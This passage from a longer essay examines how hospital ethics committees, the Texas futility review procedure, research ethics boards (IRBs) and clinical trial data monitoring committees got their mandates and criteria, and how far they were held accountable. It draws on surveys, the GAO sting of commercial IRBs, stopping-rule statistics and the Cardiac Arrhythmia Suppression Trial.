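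The court had taken the idea of a committee from an article in which a doctor, Karen Teel, described panels of physicians, social workers, lawyers and theologians discussing ethical dilemmas. But the court gave the committee a medical question, which a theologian or a social worker is poorly qualified to answer. New Jersey's *Guidelines for Health Care Facilities To Implement Procedures* dealt with this mismatch by calling the body a "Prognosis Committee". A hospital that already had an ethics committee might therefore need different people to do what the court wanted.

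Unlike the Seattle panel, a Quinlan committee had a criterion before its first case. Annas, a health law scholar at Boston University, contrasted this medical test with the one Massachusetts judges adopted soon afterwards in the Saikewicz case, which was based on what the patient would have chosen. Because the two states' courts differed, a hospital writing a charter in a third state could not be sure which test its own courts would prefer.

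In 1983 a presidential commission on medical ethics examined how to make decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves and what roles hospital committees and the courts should play. Its report included *Hospital Ethics Committees*, which contained a model bill and a national survey. Under the bill, a committee reviewing a decision would assemble a case record, including the patient's medical record and a summary of the consulting physicians' opinions. This record would have given later readers something to check, which the Seattle committee never provided.

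Accreditation did more to spread the committees. Since 1992, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required them to have a mechanism for handling ethical issues in patient care, as Faihs notes in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*. Hospitals could meet this requirement with almost any arrangement, and could choose their own members and criteria. Most committees came to teach staff about ethics, help write hospital policies, and advise on individual cases. Their advice on cases is usually not binding, so a doctor or family can ignore it.

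In 1999 and 2000, Ellen Fox and colleagues contacted a random sample of 600 hospitals for a national survey, which they published in 2007. About 81% had an ethics consultation service. The median service handled only three cases a year, and 41% of the people doing consultations had formal, supervised training in them.

When Fox's team repeated the survey about two decades later, again with a sample of 600, they estimated that the national total had nearly doubled to 68,000 consultations a year. The median was still three, because the growth was mostly in large hospitals. Consultants were no better educated than before, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28% to 19%. In a companion paper, *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021) found that 97% of the 372 hospitals answering an online survey had some kind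 of ethics programme.

Nearly every hospital has therefore met the requirement, but few check whether the service is good. The low caseload also makes it hard to rely on a mandate that emerges from deliberation, since a committee that hears three cases a year builds precedents very slowly.

### A fixed procedure in Texas

Texas law gave hospital committees much more power in disputes where a doctor wants to stop treatment keeping a patient alive and the family wants it to continue. Doctors often call such treatment futile. Thaddeus Pope (2016), in *Texas Advance Directives Act*, explains that doctors, lawyers and philosophers had spent years trying to define futility without agreeing. By the mid-1990s, many institutions had given up on a definition and turned to procedure.

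Representatives of Houston's major hospitals devised a nine-step procedure, but it had no legal force. In 1997 the legislature passed a bill based largely on the procedure, but Governor George W. Bush vetoed it. At least 24 organisations, including hospital and medical associations and groups opposed to abortion and euthanasia, then negotiated a new version, which became law in 1999. The law gave committees across the state a fixed charter, which the hospitals under review had to write with some of their strongest critics.

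The procedure had six steps:

1. The doctor refers the dispute to the hospital's ethics or medical committee, and may not sit on it for that case.
2. The hospital gives the family at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting.
3. The committee meets, and the family may attend.
4. The committee gives the family a written explanation of its decision.
5. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital tries to find somewhere else willing to treat the patient.
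6. After ten days without a transfer, the hospital may stop treatment.

A doctor or hospital that followed these steps was immune from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. A judge could extend the ten days if another hospital seemed likely to take the patient. The judge could not reconsider whether treatment should stop, on the usual reading of the law, which Pope shares. *Medical futility in Texas*, a lecture on criticisms of the law, describes the combination of a time limit, a mandatory committee and probable immunity as unique in American law.

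The Act contained no test for when treatment was inappropriate. It also contained few rules on who should sit on the committee, whereas federal regulations set membership requirements for research ethics boards. Pope cites a survey of 200 Texas hospitals in which 56% had a separate committee for these disputes. Half of those committees had five or fewer members, and most consisted entirely of doctors and administrators.

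### Whether the procedure made committees accountable

The 1999 law gave families notice of when the committee would meet, the right to attend, and a written decision. They and their lawyers could check whether the hospital had given proper notice and waited ten days. If it hadn't, it risked losing its immunity.

None of this helped families challenge the decision itself. A family that thought the committee was wrong had no standard to judge its decision by, and sometimes received no reasons for it. In one case Pope describes, the hospital used a single-page printed form with no space for an explanation. Immunity also removed the main consequence a hospital might otherwise have faced. This made it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision, even though the law had made it easier to hold a committee to its timetable.

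The lack of criteria also makes capture almost impossible to assess. In a survey covering the first five years, 40 hospitals reported 256 cases, and their committees agreed with the doctors in 178 of them, or 70%. At one large Houston hospital, the committee agreed in 30 of 34 cases between 2000 and 2013. The committees in the survey were not simply rubber stamps, since they refused the doctor in three cases out of ten. But without criteria in the Act, there is no way to tell whether they should have refused more or less often.

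In a 2006 lawsuit, opponents of the law suggested that a Houston hospital had started the procedure to hide its own mistake. The patient had suffered brain damage after her breathing tube came out, and her Medicaid benefits had run out. Whether or not the allegation was true, a committee of the hospital's own staff was judging a case in which the hospital had money at stake, and it did not have to explain its decision in terms that an outsider could test.

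Kapottos and Youngner defend the law in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law*. They point out that the drafters left futility undefined on purpose, and they think the law works constructively in the cases that reach review. People had failed for so long to agree on a definition that insisting on one might have meant having no law at all. Pope replies that criteria can be useful without being complete. Legislators could have ruled out illegitimate reasons, such as the patient's race, and listed situations in which many doctors already agree, such as when a patient will never survive outside intensive care. That seems right, and it would have taken the drafters little effort.

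Another defence is that the committees improved on what came before. "The doctor would just decide," a physician told the Texas Medical Association, adding that committees had allowed more time to discuss a controversial decision. But Pope reports that, in these disputes at least, doctors usually gave way to families because they feared being sued. If so, the law mainly strengthened the doctor's position, since it gave doctors immunity if they went through the committee.

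The drafters also hoped to encourage dialogue and keep disputes out of court, as they explained in Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes*. Early figures from Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas show little change in how often families agreed to stop treatment. They agreed in 12 of 14 futility cases (86%) in the 12 months before the law, and eventually agreed in 32 of 36 (89%) in the first 16 months under it. The numbers are too small to support any further conclusion. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, since some families may agree only because they know the hospital will win.

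### The 2023 amendments

The legislature rewrote much of the procedure in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), which took effect that September.

| Part of the mandate | 1999 Act | After the 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | Five considerations, and a ban on judging the patient's quality of life |
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Written decision | An explanation of any length | The reasoning, the patient's major conditions, and a statement that the committee followed the criteria |
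| Time to find a transfer | 10 days | 25 days |
| Reporting | None | Hospitals report each case to the state, which publishes totals |
| Role of the courts | May extend the time limit | May extend the time limit |

The committee must now consider whether the treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, cause severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh, or seriously worsen other life-threatening problems. It must also consider the prevailing standard of care and the patient's documented wishes. It may not count a disability the patient had before admission unless it is medically relevant.

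Like the Seattle factors, these considerations have no assigned weights, so two committees could still reach different decisions about similar patients. But they are much narrower, so a committee can't openly rely on a patient's job, savings or churchgoing. A family can also compare the committee's written reasons with a public list. The same legislature could have done most of this in 1999, when it was writing the procedure.

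The new criteria came out of eight months of negotiation between hospitals, doctors, Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups. Robert Fine, a Baylor doctor and longtime defender of the law, told the Texas Hospital Association, for *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals*, that it was the first time in 20 years that all the organisations involved had negotiated together. A mandate that emerges from deliberation needs someone to collect the cases, and nobody in Texas had that job. Committees had been judging cases for 24 years, but their explanations went to families and into medical records, and hospitals did not have to report them, so the negotiators had no shared body of decisions to work from.

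The reporting rule was meant to fill part of this gap, but it is of limited value to critics because the law keeps individual reports confidential and bars their use in lawsuits against hospitals and in disciplinary proceedings. The state received no reports for the last four months of 2023, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025). That alone means little, because hospitals have 180 days to file. But Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) finds that later reports also show almost no hospitals using the procedure, and suggests four possible reasons. Staff may be settling disputes by talking to families, families may be giving in because they expect to lose, doctors may be giving in to avoid trouble, or hospitals may not be reporting their cases. Only the first would be good news, and the published totals don't show which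 of these is happening.

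## Research ethics boards: principles written after cases, then fixed in regulation

The members of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects judged cases together before they wrote their principles, which the US government then turned into regulations for thousands of research ethics boards. Congress created the commission through the National Research Act of 1974 in response to the government's syphilis study at Tuskegee, which enrolled hundreds of African American men from 1932. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the press exposed the study in 1972.

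### How the National Commission reached its principles

Congress fixed most of the commission's mandate in the Act. The secretary of the health department, which paid for much of the country's medical research, would appoint 11 members, five of them researchers with experience of human subjects. The commission could only advise, but the secretary had to publish its recommendations and give public reasons for rejecting any. Congress also listed the commission's tasks. One was the very general task of identifying the basic ethical principles for research on people. Another was to report on research on living fetuses within about four months. This was urgent because Congress had suspended federal support for most such research until the commission reported.

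The members started with fetal research and published their recommendations in 1975. In February 1976 they spent four days discussing principles at the Belmont conference centre, and over the next two years they reported on research involving prisoners, psychosurgery and children. The Belmont Report, published in 1979, contains three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens of research.

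Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, described its deliberations in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from particular cases and compares new ones with them. Jonsen and Toulmin recalled that commissioners from very different backgrounds usually agreed on what to recommend about a given kind of research but gave different reasons for their votes. They concluded that the members were surer of their judgements about cases than of any principle behind them. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

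Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted much of the Belmont Report, remembered it differently. He recalled the members moving back and forth between using principles to argue about cases and using cases to test the principles. The 1975 report on fetal research partly supports him, since it already listed avoiding harm, fair treatment and informed consent among the general principles for research. The members also didn't always agree on cases. David Louisell, a law professor on the commission, dissented from that report.

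None of the three was a neutral witness. Jonsen and Toulmin wrote their book to defend casuistry, and Beauchamp co-wrote the best-known principle-based textbook of medical ethics. Their accounts are compatible on the main point, that the members settled several hard questions before they agreed on a statement of principles. But Beauchamp's evidence rules out the stronger claim that the members had no principles in mind at the time.

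The commission is also an imperfect model for a company's review body. Its "cases" were whole categories of research, and it had a staff, held public hearings and commissioned papers. More importantly, Congress had told the members to write the principles down. The Seattle dialysis committee had no such instruction and never turned its decisions into usable tests. The commission's experience therefore supports judging cases first, but mainly where the review body is required to write up the results.

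### From three principles to federal criteria

The commission also studied the boards that review individual studies. The 1974 Act required institutions that wanted health department money for research on people to set up an institutional review board, or IRB. The commission found that federal agencies had differently worded rules and extra requirements, which made the rules harder for boards to apply. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that the commission wanted the health department to be the sole authority, and that in 1981 a later presidential commission urged every agency to adopt the department's regulations. Agencies adopted a shared policy, the Common Rule, in 1991.

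An IRB must have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be a scientist, one a non-scientist and one unconnected with the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Institutional officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. Few hospital ethics committees have similar power.

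The criteria for approval are in section 46.111 of the health department's regulations. Members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce, and that the researchers will select subjects fairly. They must also check informed consent, privacy, safety monitoring where appropriate, and extra safeguards for vulnerable people such as children.

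IRBs are useful for comparing the three orders because their charter was fixed early and the host university did not write it. The university chooses the members and pays for the board, but it has to accept the government's criteria. If fixed criteria are enough to keep a review body consistent and on task, IRBs should be both.

### Which criteria the boards discuss

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres and read the 104 applications that members discussed there. For each criterion, they set aside the applications that already dealt with it adequately and counted how often members failed to mention it when discussing the rest.

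| Criterion | Reviews that needed a discussion | Reviews in which nobody mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

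In 92 of the 104 reviews, members questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes to them. But in more than half of the reviews where members needed to compare risks with benefits, nobody brought up the comparison. Lidz told Relias Media, for *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, that members often assume research is a good thing, and that whether a study will teach anyone anything is "a really hard question for an IRB".

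The regulations are also most detailed on consent. They list what researchers have to tell a subject, so a board member can read a form and find what is missing. But they give no method for comparing a small chance of liver damage with a possible advance in treatment. The pattern fits the earlier hiring experiments, in which people kept to specific requirements better than to general values. A simpler explanation is that the consent form is the one document every member can understand.

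A board that doesn't discuss a criterion in a meeting may still have considered it. Staff may have settled the matter beforehand, and in large trials a separate committee often monitors the data. But these boards were at leading centres and their members knew they were being recorded, so ordinary boards may do worse. Lidz was impressed by the discussions and suggested that the chair keep a checklist. That would probably get every criterion mentioned, though members could still cover the comparison of risks and benefits in a single sentence.

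### The same study at 43 sites

Lee Green and colleagues (2006) found that boards applied the same rules differently when they tried to run an observational study at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced board member can approve a study with minimal risk. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full board review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

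Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the research team spent about 4,680 hours on the process. Most resubmission requests concerned the wording of consent documents. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted.

This was a single study, and the people judging the boards were applicants whom the boards had kept waiting, so their view of which changes increased risk may be biased. But the four outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the same study cannot be both exempt from review and too dangerous to allow. Other studies have also found disagreement. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers research on ethics boards, and 61 of the works it includes (31%) looked at variation between boards. Several of those that compared boards with an official standard found that the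 boards interpreted the same guidelines differently.

The sociologist Laura Stark sat in on board meetings and saw members assess new studies by comparing them with ones they had handled before. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), she calls these earlier decisions "local precedents". For example, a board that once received a complaint about a survey asking students about suicide may demand a counsellor's phone number on every later survey about mood. Another board that never had such a complaint might approve the same survey unchanged. Relying on local precedents keeps each board fairly consistent with its own past decisions but not with other boards.

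The government set the criteria in advance, but it used words such as "reasonable" and "equitable", and each board has worked out what they mean from its own cases. These local precedents are a second mandate that emerged under the fixed one. IRBs keep minutes that federal inspectors can read, but they have no duty to publish their decisions. No higher board hears appeals, so a researcher who thinks another board is right has no way to make the two agree.

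### Whether the boards' mission has crept

In 2006 C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues argued in *Science* that boards were spending more and more time on low-risk work, such as interviews by journalists and oral historians, and on documenting their own procedures, which left less time for hard ethical questions. They called this "mission creep" and blamed it partly on boards' fear of federal regulators, who had suspended research at several universities that broke the rules.

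The American Association of University Professors approved a report with a similar complaint that June, *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), but the report put much of the blame on the federal regulations themselves. The Common Rule defined research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge, whatever its risks. Many universities had also chosen to promise the government that they would apply the rule to all their research, including work without federal money. A board that reviewed a historian's interviews could therefore answer that it had not drifted and was carrying out its mandate as written.

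Defenders of the boards also point out that an interview can do serious harm. Someone who describes their drug use or a violent employer may lose a job, or worse, if the notes leak. That is a good reason to review risky interviews, but it doesn't justify requiring a long form for low-risk ones. The complaint about paperwork remains largely unanswered, and the recordings that Lidz and colleagues made a few years later are consistent with that complaint.

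A second kind of creep concerns the science. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that boards often ask investigators to change a study's design, which people in the field usually consider outside a board's mission. But section 46.111 requires researchers to minimise risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design". A member who wants a better control group can cite that phrase, since a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The wording is loose enough that neither side can show the other has misread it, so it is also hard to establish that a board has drifted from its mandate.

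The government addressed part of the complaint by openly changing the mandate. The revised Common Rule of 2017 removed oral history and journalism from the definition of research, exempted more kinds of low-risk study, and ended repeat reviews for many minimal-risk studies. These changes took effect in January 2019, more than 12 years after the complaint in *Science*. Boards could have cut their own paperwork sooner, but they had no power to narrow the federal definition. The delay may have lost them some cooperation from investigators. Klitzman (2011), in *The Ethics Police?*, cites research suggesting that investigators who feel a board has treated them unfairly are more likely to feel justified in avoiding its rules.

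### A fake device and a commercial board

Some IRBs are independent businesses that belong to no university or hospital and charge for their reviews, so they may lose a client by refusing a study. GAO investigators tested three of these boards in 2008 and 2009, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device meant to help women heal after surgery. They made the device resemble examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

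One board approved the study by seven votes to none. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe" and that no risk assessment was needed, because the company claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The members had not seen the animal tests mentioned in the application, and the main change they wanted was a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level.

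The other two boards asked so many technical questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". All three were commercial boards working under the same federal criteria, so neither the criteria nor the fees alone can explain the difference. The test doesn't measure how common such failures are, because GAO chose boards that required little initial paperwork.

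Coast IRB of Colorado Springs approved the study, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Its chief executive told Congress that the operation was illegal and that no real client had ever defrauded the company (Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, 2009). Boards have to rely on applicants' honesty to some extent, and none of the three questioned the forged licence. But the two boards that objected only had to notice that they had no evidence the device was safe, which they could do without detecting the fraud.

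A single careless approval isn't capture. The aftermath is better evidence about accountability. GAO could compare the minutes with a public list of criteria, and Coast agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and then closed, though it took an undercover operation to bring that about.

Routine oversight had done much less. The investigators also created a fake IRB, registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for trials involving invasive surgery. HHS then accepted an application from the fake device company that named the fake board as its reviewer. Three HHS employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 such applications a month, and officials told GAO that further checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff.

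### Members' ties and the owners' interests

University boards also have conflicts of interest. In a survey that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Financial ties found among clinical trials*, 36% of 574 academic board members said they'd had a financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as research funding, consulting work or stock. More than 85% said their colleagues' relationships didn't influence their decisions, though people may not notice such influence or want to admit it.

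Eric Campbell, who led the survey, repeated it about a decade later. *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015) reports that the share of members with industry ties had not changed significantly, but fewer members felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study. According to MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships*, 80% of members with a conflict now disclosed it, up from 55%, and 68% always left the room during the discussion, up from 38%. A quarter of them had still voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

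Those votes broke federal regulations, as Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) points out. The figures come from members' own answers, so the real rate could be higher. The federal ban on such votes didn't change between the two dates, which suggests the improvement came from how institutions applied it. In 2015 about a third of members still didn't know whether their board had a policy on conflicts.

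A larger gap in the regulations is that they don't require a board to manage the conflicts of interest of the organisation that runs it, although they do forbid a member with a conflict to take part. A university earns money from the research its board reviews. A commercial board's owners earn money from each review, and may also invest in the companies that submit studies. Ten of the 11 organisations that GAO questioned for its 2023 report had their own procedures for managing such conflicts, such as keeping sales staff off the board. The sample was small, and several experts told GAO that there was little evidence such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

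Commercial boards have meanwhile taken over much of the work. Independent boards made up only 2% of American IRBs in 2021, but they reviewed 48% of the drug research in FDA data, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise by slowing university research. Private equity firms have bought and merged many of these boards. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for 92% of the independent boards' share, or about 44% of all the research in the data.

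Some experts GAO interviewed worried that boards with such owners would approve studies quickly to please clients. Others praised the boards' trained staff and resources. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards attached to institutions reported about 18 weeks. It is not known whether the faster reviews are worse, because neither the FDA nor the HHS office that oversees IRBs has assessed how well any boards protect people.

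Inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, but they visit few of them. The HHS office aims for three or four routine inspections a year. About 1,800 organisations run IRBs, although not all of them come under its authority. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. It later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

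GAO had also recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure whether boards protect people and adopt any suitable ones. It later closed that recommendation as implemented after the agencies had met with experts, though they had adopted no new measure. As of December 2025, the HHS office still had no annual assessment of whether it was inspecting enough boards, and HHS blamed staff cuts for some of the delay. Inspections can show the government whether a board has followed its charter, but half a century after the National Research Act, it still cannot tell whether that compliance makes research safer.

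### One board for many sites

Regulators have dealt with disagreement between boards mainly by having fewer boards review each study. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would expect a single board to review each multi-site study it funds. The Common Rule has had a similar requirement since January 2020. According to eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, an institution taking part in a study with others "must rely upon approval by a single IRB" for the part of the research conducted in the United States.

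The FDA's rules, which cover privately funded drug trials that the Common Rule doesn't reach, are different. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed making single review compulsory, but the regulation in force in February 2026, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, only allows institutions to share a review. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up American drug trials, described the FDA as still "considering rulemaking". In July, the law firm Ropes & Gray still listed the change as a potential one in *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). A formal rule can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

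HHS argues that when dozens of sites review an identical document, the extra work brings no matching benefit to participants. Green's 43 sites are a good example of that waste, but the fake device shows how separate reviews can protect participants. If the invented company had planned a trial at three hospitals, each using a different one of the three boards that GAO tested, two hospitals would have kept their patients out of it. With a single review and a free choice of board, the company could have gone to Coast and started the trial at all three.

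Single review also hides the disagreement without settling it. If one of Green's 43 sites had reviewed the study for all the others, the researchers would have got one answer, but it could have been an exemption, a full review or a refusal, depending on the site. GAO's sources expected independent boards to get much of this work because they have more experience reviewing for many sites. A board that handles thousands of studies can build precedents far faster than a hospital committee with three cases a year, and hundreds of institutions may then follow its reading of "reasonable" risk. Two private companies can now supply that reading for nearly half of the drug research in the FDA's data, without having to publish it.

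## Clinical trial monitoring committees: a charter agreed before the data are seen

An IRB decides whether a clinical trial may begin. Many large trials also have a second review body, the data monitoring committee, which watches the results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors from outside the trial and at least one statistician. At regular meetings, they compare patients on the new treatment with patients on a placebo or an older treatment, and advise the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) to continue, change or stop the trial.

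Normally, only the committee and the statistician who prepares its figures see results by treatment group. The FDA warns sponsors that people who know how a trial is going may change how they run it or analyse it. An advisory group to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal committees in 1967 out of a similar worry, that people who design a trial may not judge its early results objectively. Because it sees these results, a monitoring committee knows more about how the treatment is working than the sponsor does, which is unusual for a review body. The Seattle dialysis panel, for example, depended on doctors for its information.

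### Who writes the charter, and when

The sponsor generally appoints the committee's members and often drafts their charter. The members then discuss it at a first meeting, ideally before the trial starts, when they can still suggest changes to the trial's design. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) also allows the members to write the charter, subject to the sponsor's agreement. The charter normally covers the meeting schedule, conflicts of interest, the format of reports and who may see the interim results. The sponsor usually proposes the statistical rules for stopping early, and the committee reviews them before they become final.

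The FDA is fairly flexible about who writes the charter, but it wants the sponsor and the committee to agree on it before anyone looks at results by treatment group. It may ask to see the charter well before then. The FDA reasons that a charter written in advance shows that nobody adjusted the procedures to suit the results. Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment showed a similar benefit from committing early. Committee members can meet before they agree on the charter and still get this benefit. Axon, which makes police equipment, later had its AI ethics board settle its operating rules at a first meeting too.

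Queen Mary University of London's *DAMOCLES Charter DMC* (2022) is a version of a template that British researchers published in 2005, after surveying trials and interviewing experienced committee members. The template has ten sections, from the committee's role to what it does after the trial ends. Each committee is meant to decide in advance how many members must attend, how they will reach a decision, and what will happen if the sponsor rejects their advice. Under one sample criterion, members should speak up when the results "are likely to convince a broad range of clinicians". This criterion leaves a lot to judgement, so the template also has a place for the statistical guidelines.

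The FDA's 2006 guidance is still in force, though its recommendations don't bind sponsors. The agency published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but still listed it as not in effect in July 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the draft would have every member document agreement to the charter before any interim analysis, and preferably before the first patient enrols. It would also bar members from continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from pay for the committee's work.

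On 2 November 2026, NIH proposed requiring all clinical research it supports, not only clinical trials, to have an approved monitoring plan before work with participants begins, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

*Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight*, a 2023 article in the journal *Clinical Trials*, points out that outside bodies generally do not review committees' charters. The FDA can ask for a charter, but a patient or journalist usually can't compare a committee's advice with the rules it agreed to.

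### Why the stopping rule comes first

Suppose a committee looks at the results five times, once after each fifth of the data arrives. At each look the statistician calculates *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). A result is usually called statistically significant if *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which happens 5% of the time at any one look if the drug does nothing.

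A committee that applies this test at all five looks has five chances to be fooled. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. They aren't independent, because each look includes all the earlier data, and the true figure is about 14%. (DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) put it at nearly 19%, which is the figure for ten looks.)

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming found a way to bring the rate back to 5%. Give each fifth of the data a score that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 if the drug does nothing. After *k* looks, the running total *S* has a standard deviation of √*k*, so

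*z* = *S* / √*k*

O'Brien and Fleming use the same limit for the running total at every look. For five looks, a limit of 4.56 gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold for *z* at look *k* is therefore 4.56/√*k*, which starts very high and falls as the data accumulate.

| Look | Share of data | Chance of a false alarm so far if the threshold is always 1.96 | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for *z* | Equivalent p-value |
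|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The last threshold is only slightly above 1.96, so the earlier looks make it only slightly harder for a trial that runs to the end to reach significance. The strict early thresholds guard against stopping a trial because of early results that later reverse, as they did in a trial of the heart drug atenolol described by DeMets and colleagues. Early on, more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo, by about two standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and after 16,000 patients the drug turned out to reduce deaths by 15%.

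The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be 5% only if the committee picks its rule before it sees the data. Stuart Pocock devised another valid rule, which uses the same threshold at every look, about 2.41 for five looks. If *z* is 2.5 at the second look, Pocock's rule would stop the trial but O'Brien and Fleming's would not. Each rule has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but a committee that sees the data and then chooses whichever rule supports stopping has a higher one. This can happen without dishonesty, because members could sincerely prefer either rule.

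### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many American doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People with these irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed them well, so doctors widely expected the drugs to save lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, sponsored a trial of these two drugs and a third, moricizine. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe what the trial's monitoring board did at each meeting.

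The investigators had planned a one-sided test, for benefit only, with a 5% chance of a false claim of benefit. They weren't aiming to prove harm, and they thought a board was unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it. The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and recommended two changes. The first lowered the allowed chance of a false claim of benefit to 2.5%, which reduced the trial's chance of detecting the hoped-for benefit from 90% to about 85%. The second added a matching boundary for harm, which the board called advisory.

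In January 1988, still without outcome data, the members decided to view the two groups under code names, but agreed that they could break the code if necessary. They finalised the monitoring plan only in September, at the same meeting where they first saw results. This order differed from the one the FDA would later recommend, although the boundary for harm had been set 18 months before that meeting.

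Those first results showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The members chose not to learn which treatment each group was receiving, because 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end, and planned to meet again in six months. In retrospect, these counts would have crossed the boundary for harm. But some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the updated counts of 10 and 22 would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for that decision would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

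The gap widened over the winter, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the institute in late January 1989. The institute saw the figures by treatment on 13 February, more than two weeks before the board did. A commercial sponsor with such early access might have been tempted to protect its drug. On 2 March the board learned which treatment each group had received, and asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths.

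When the board met on 16 and 17 April, the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the boundary for harm. Fifty-six patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 assigned to the matching placebos. The board recommended stopping both drugs and told the institute the same day.

The board might well have stopped them without a boundary, since those numbers would alarm almost anyone. The boundary was probably more useful for persuading the many cardiologists who believed in the drugs, because the board could show them a test for harm that it had chosen before the first patient enrolled. DeMets helped invent the method behind the boundary, so he isn't a neutral judge of its value, but the dates support him on this point.

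The choice of stopping boundary also mattered. Of the 42 sudden cardiac deaths in the comparison, 33 were on the drugs and 9 on placebo. If the drugs had no effect, a gap of 24 would be roughly 3.7 standard errors (24/√42). With about 15% of the expected deaths recorded, an O'Brien-Fleming threshold would have been about 5.3 standard errors (2.04/√0.15). The board had used a more flexible method with a lower threshold at that stage. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, it could have stopped the drugs only on judgement.

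The board still had to use judgement on moricizine, which had too few deaths to assess. It recommended continuing to test the drug in a redesigned trial, which added a placebo group to the two weeks when patients first tried it. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo, and the board ended the trial. The original design would not have allowed this comparison. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a board will probably face surprises however detailed its charter is.

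### Why the boundaries are advisory

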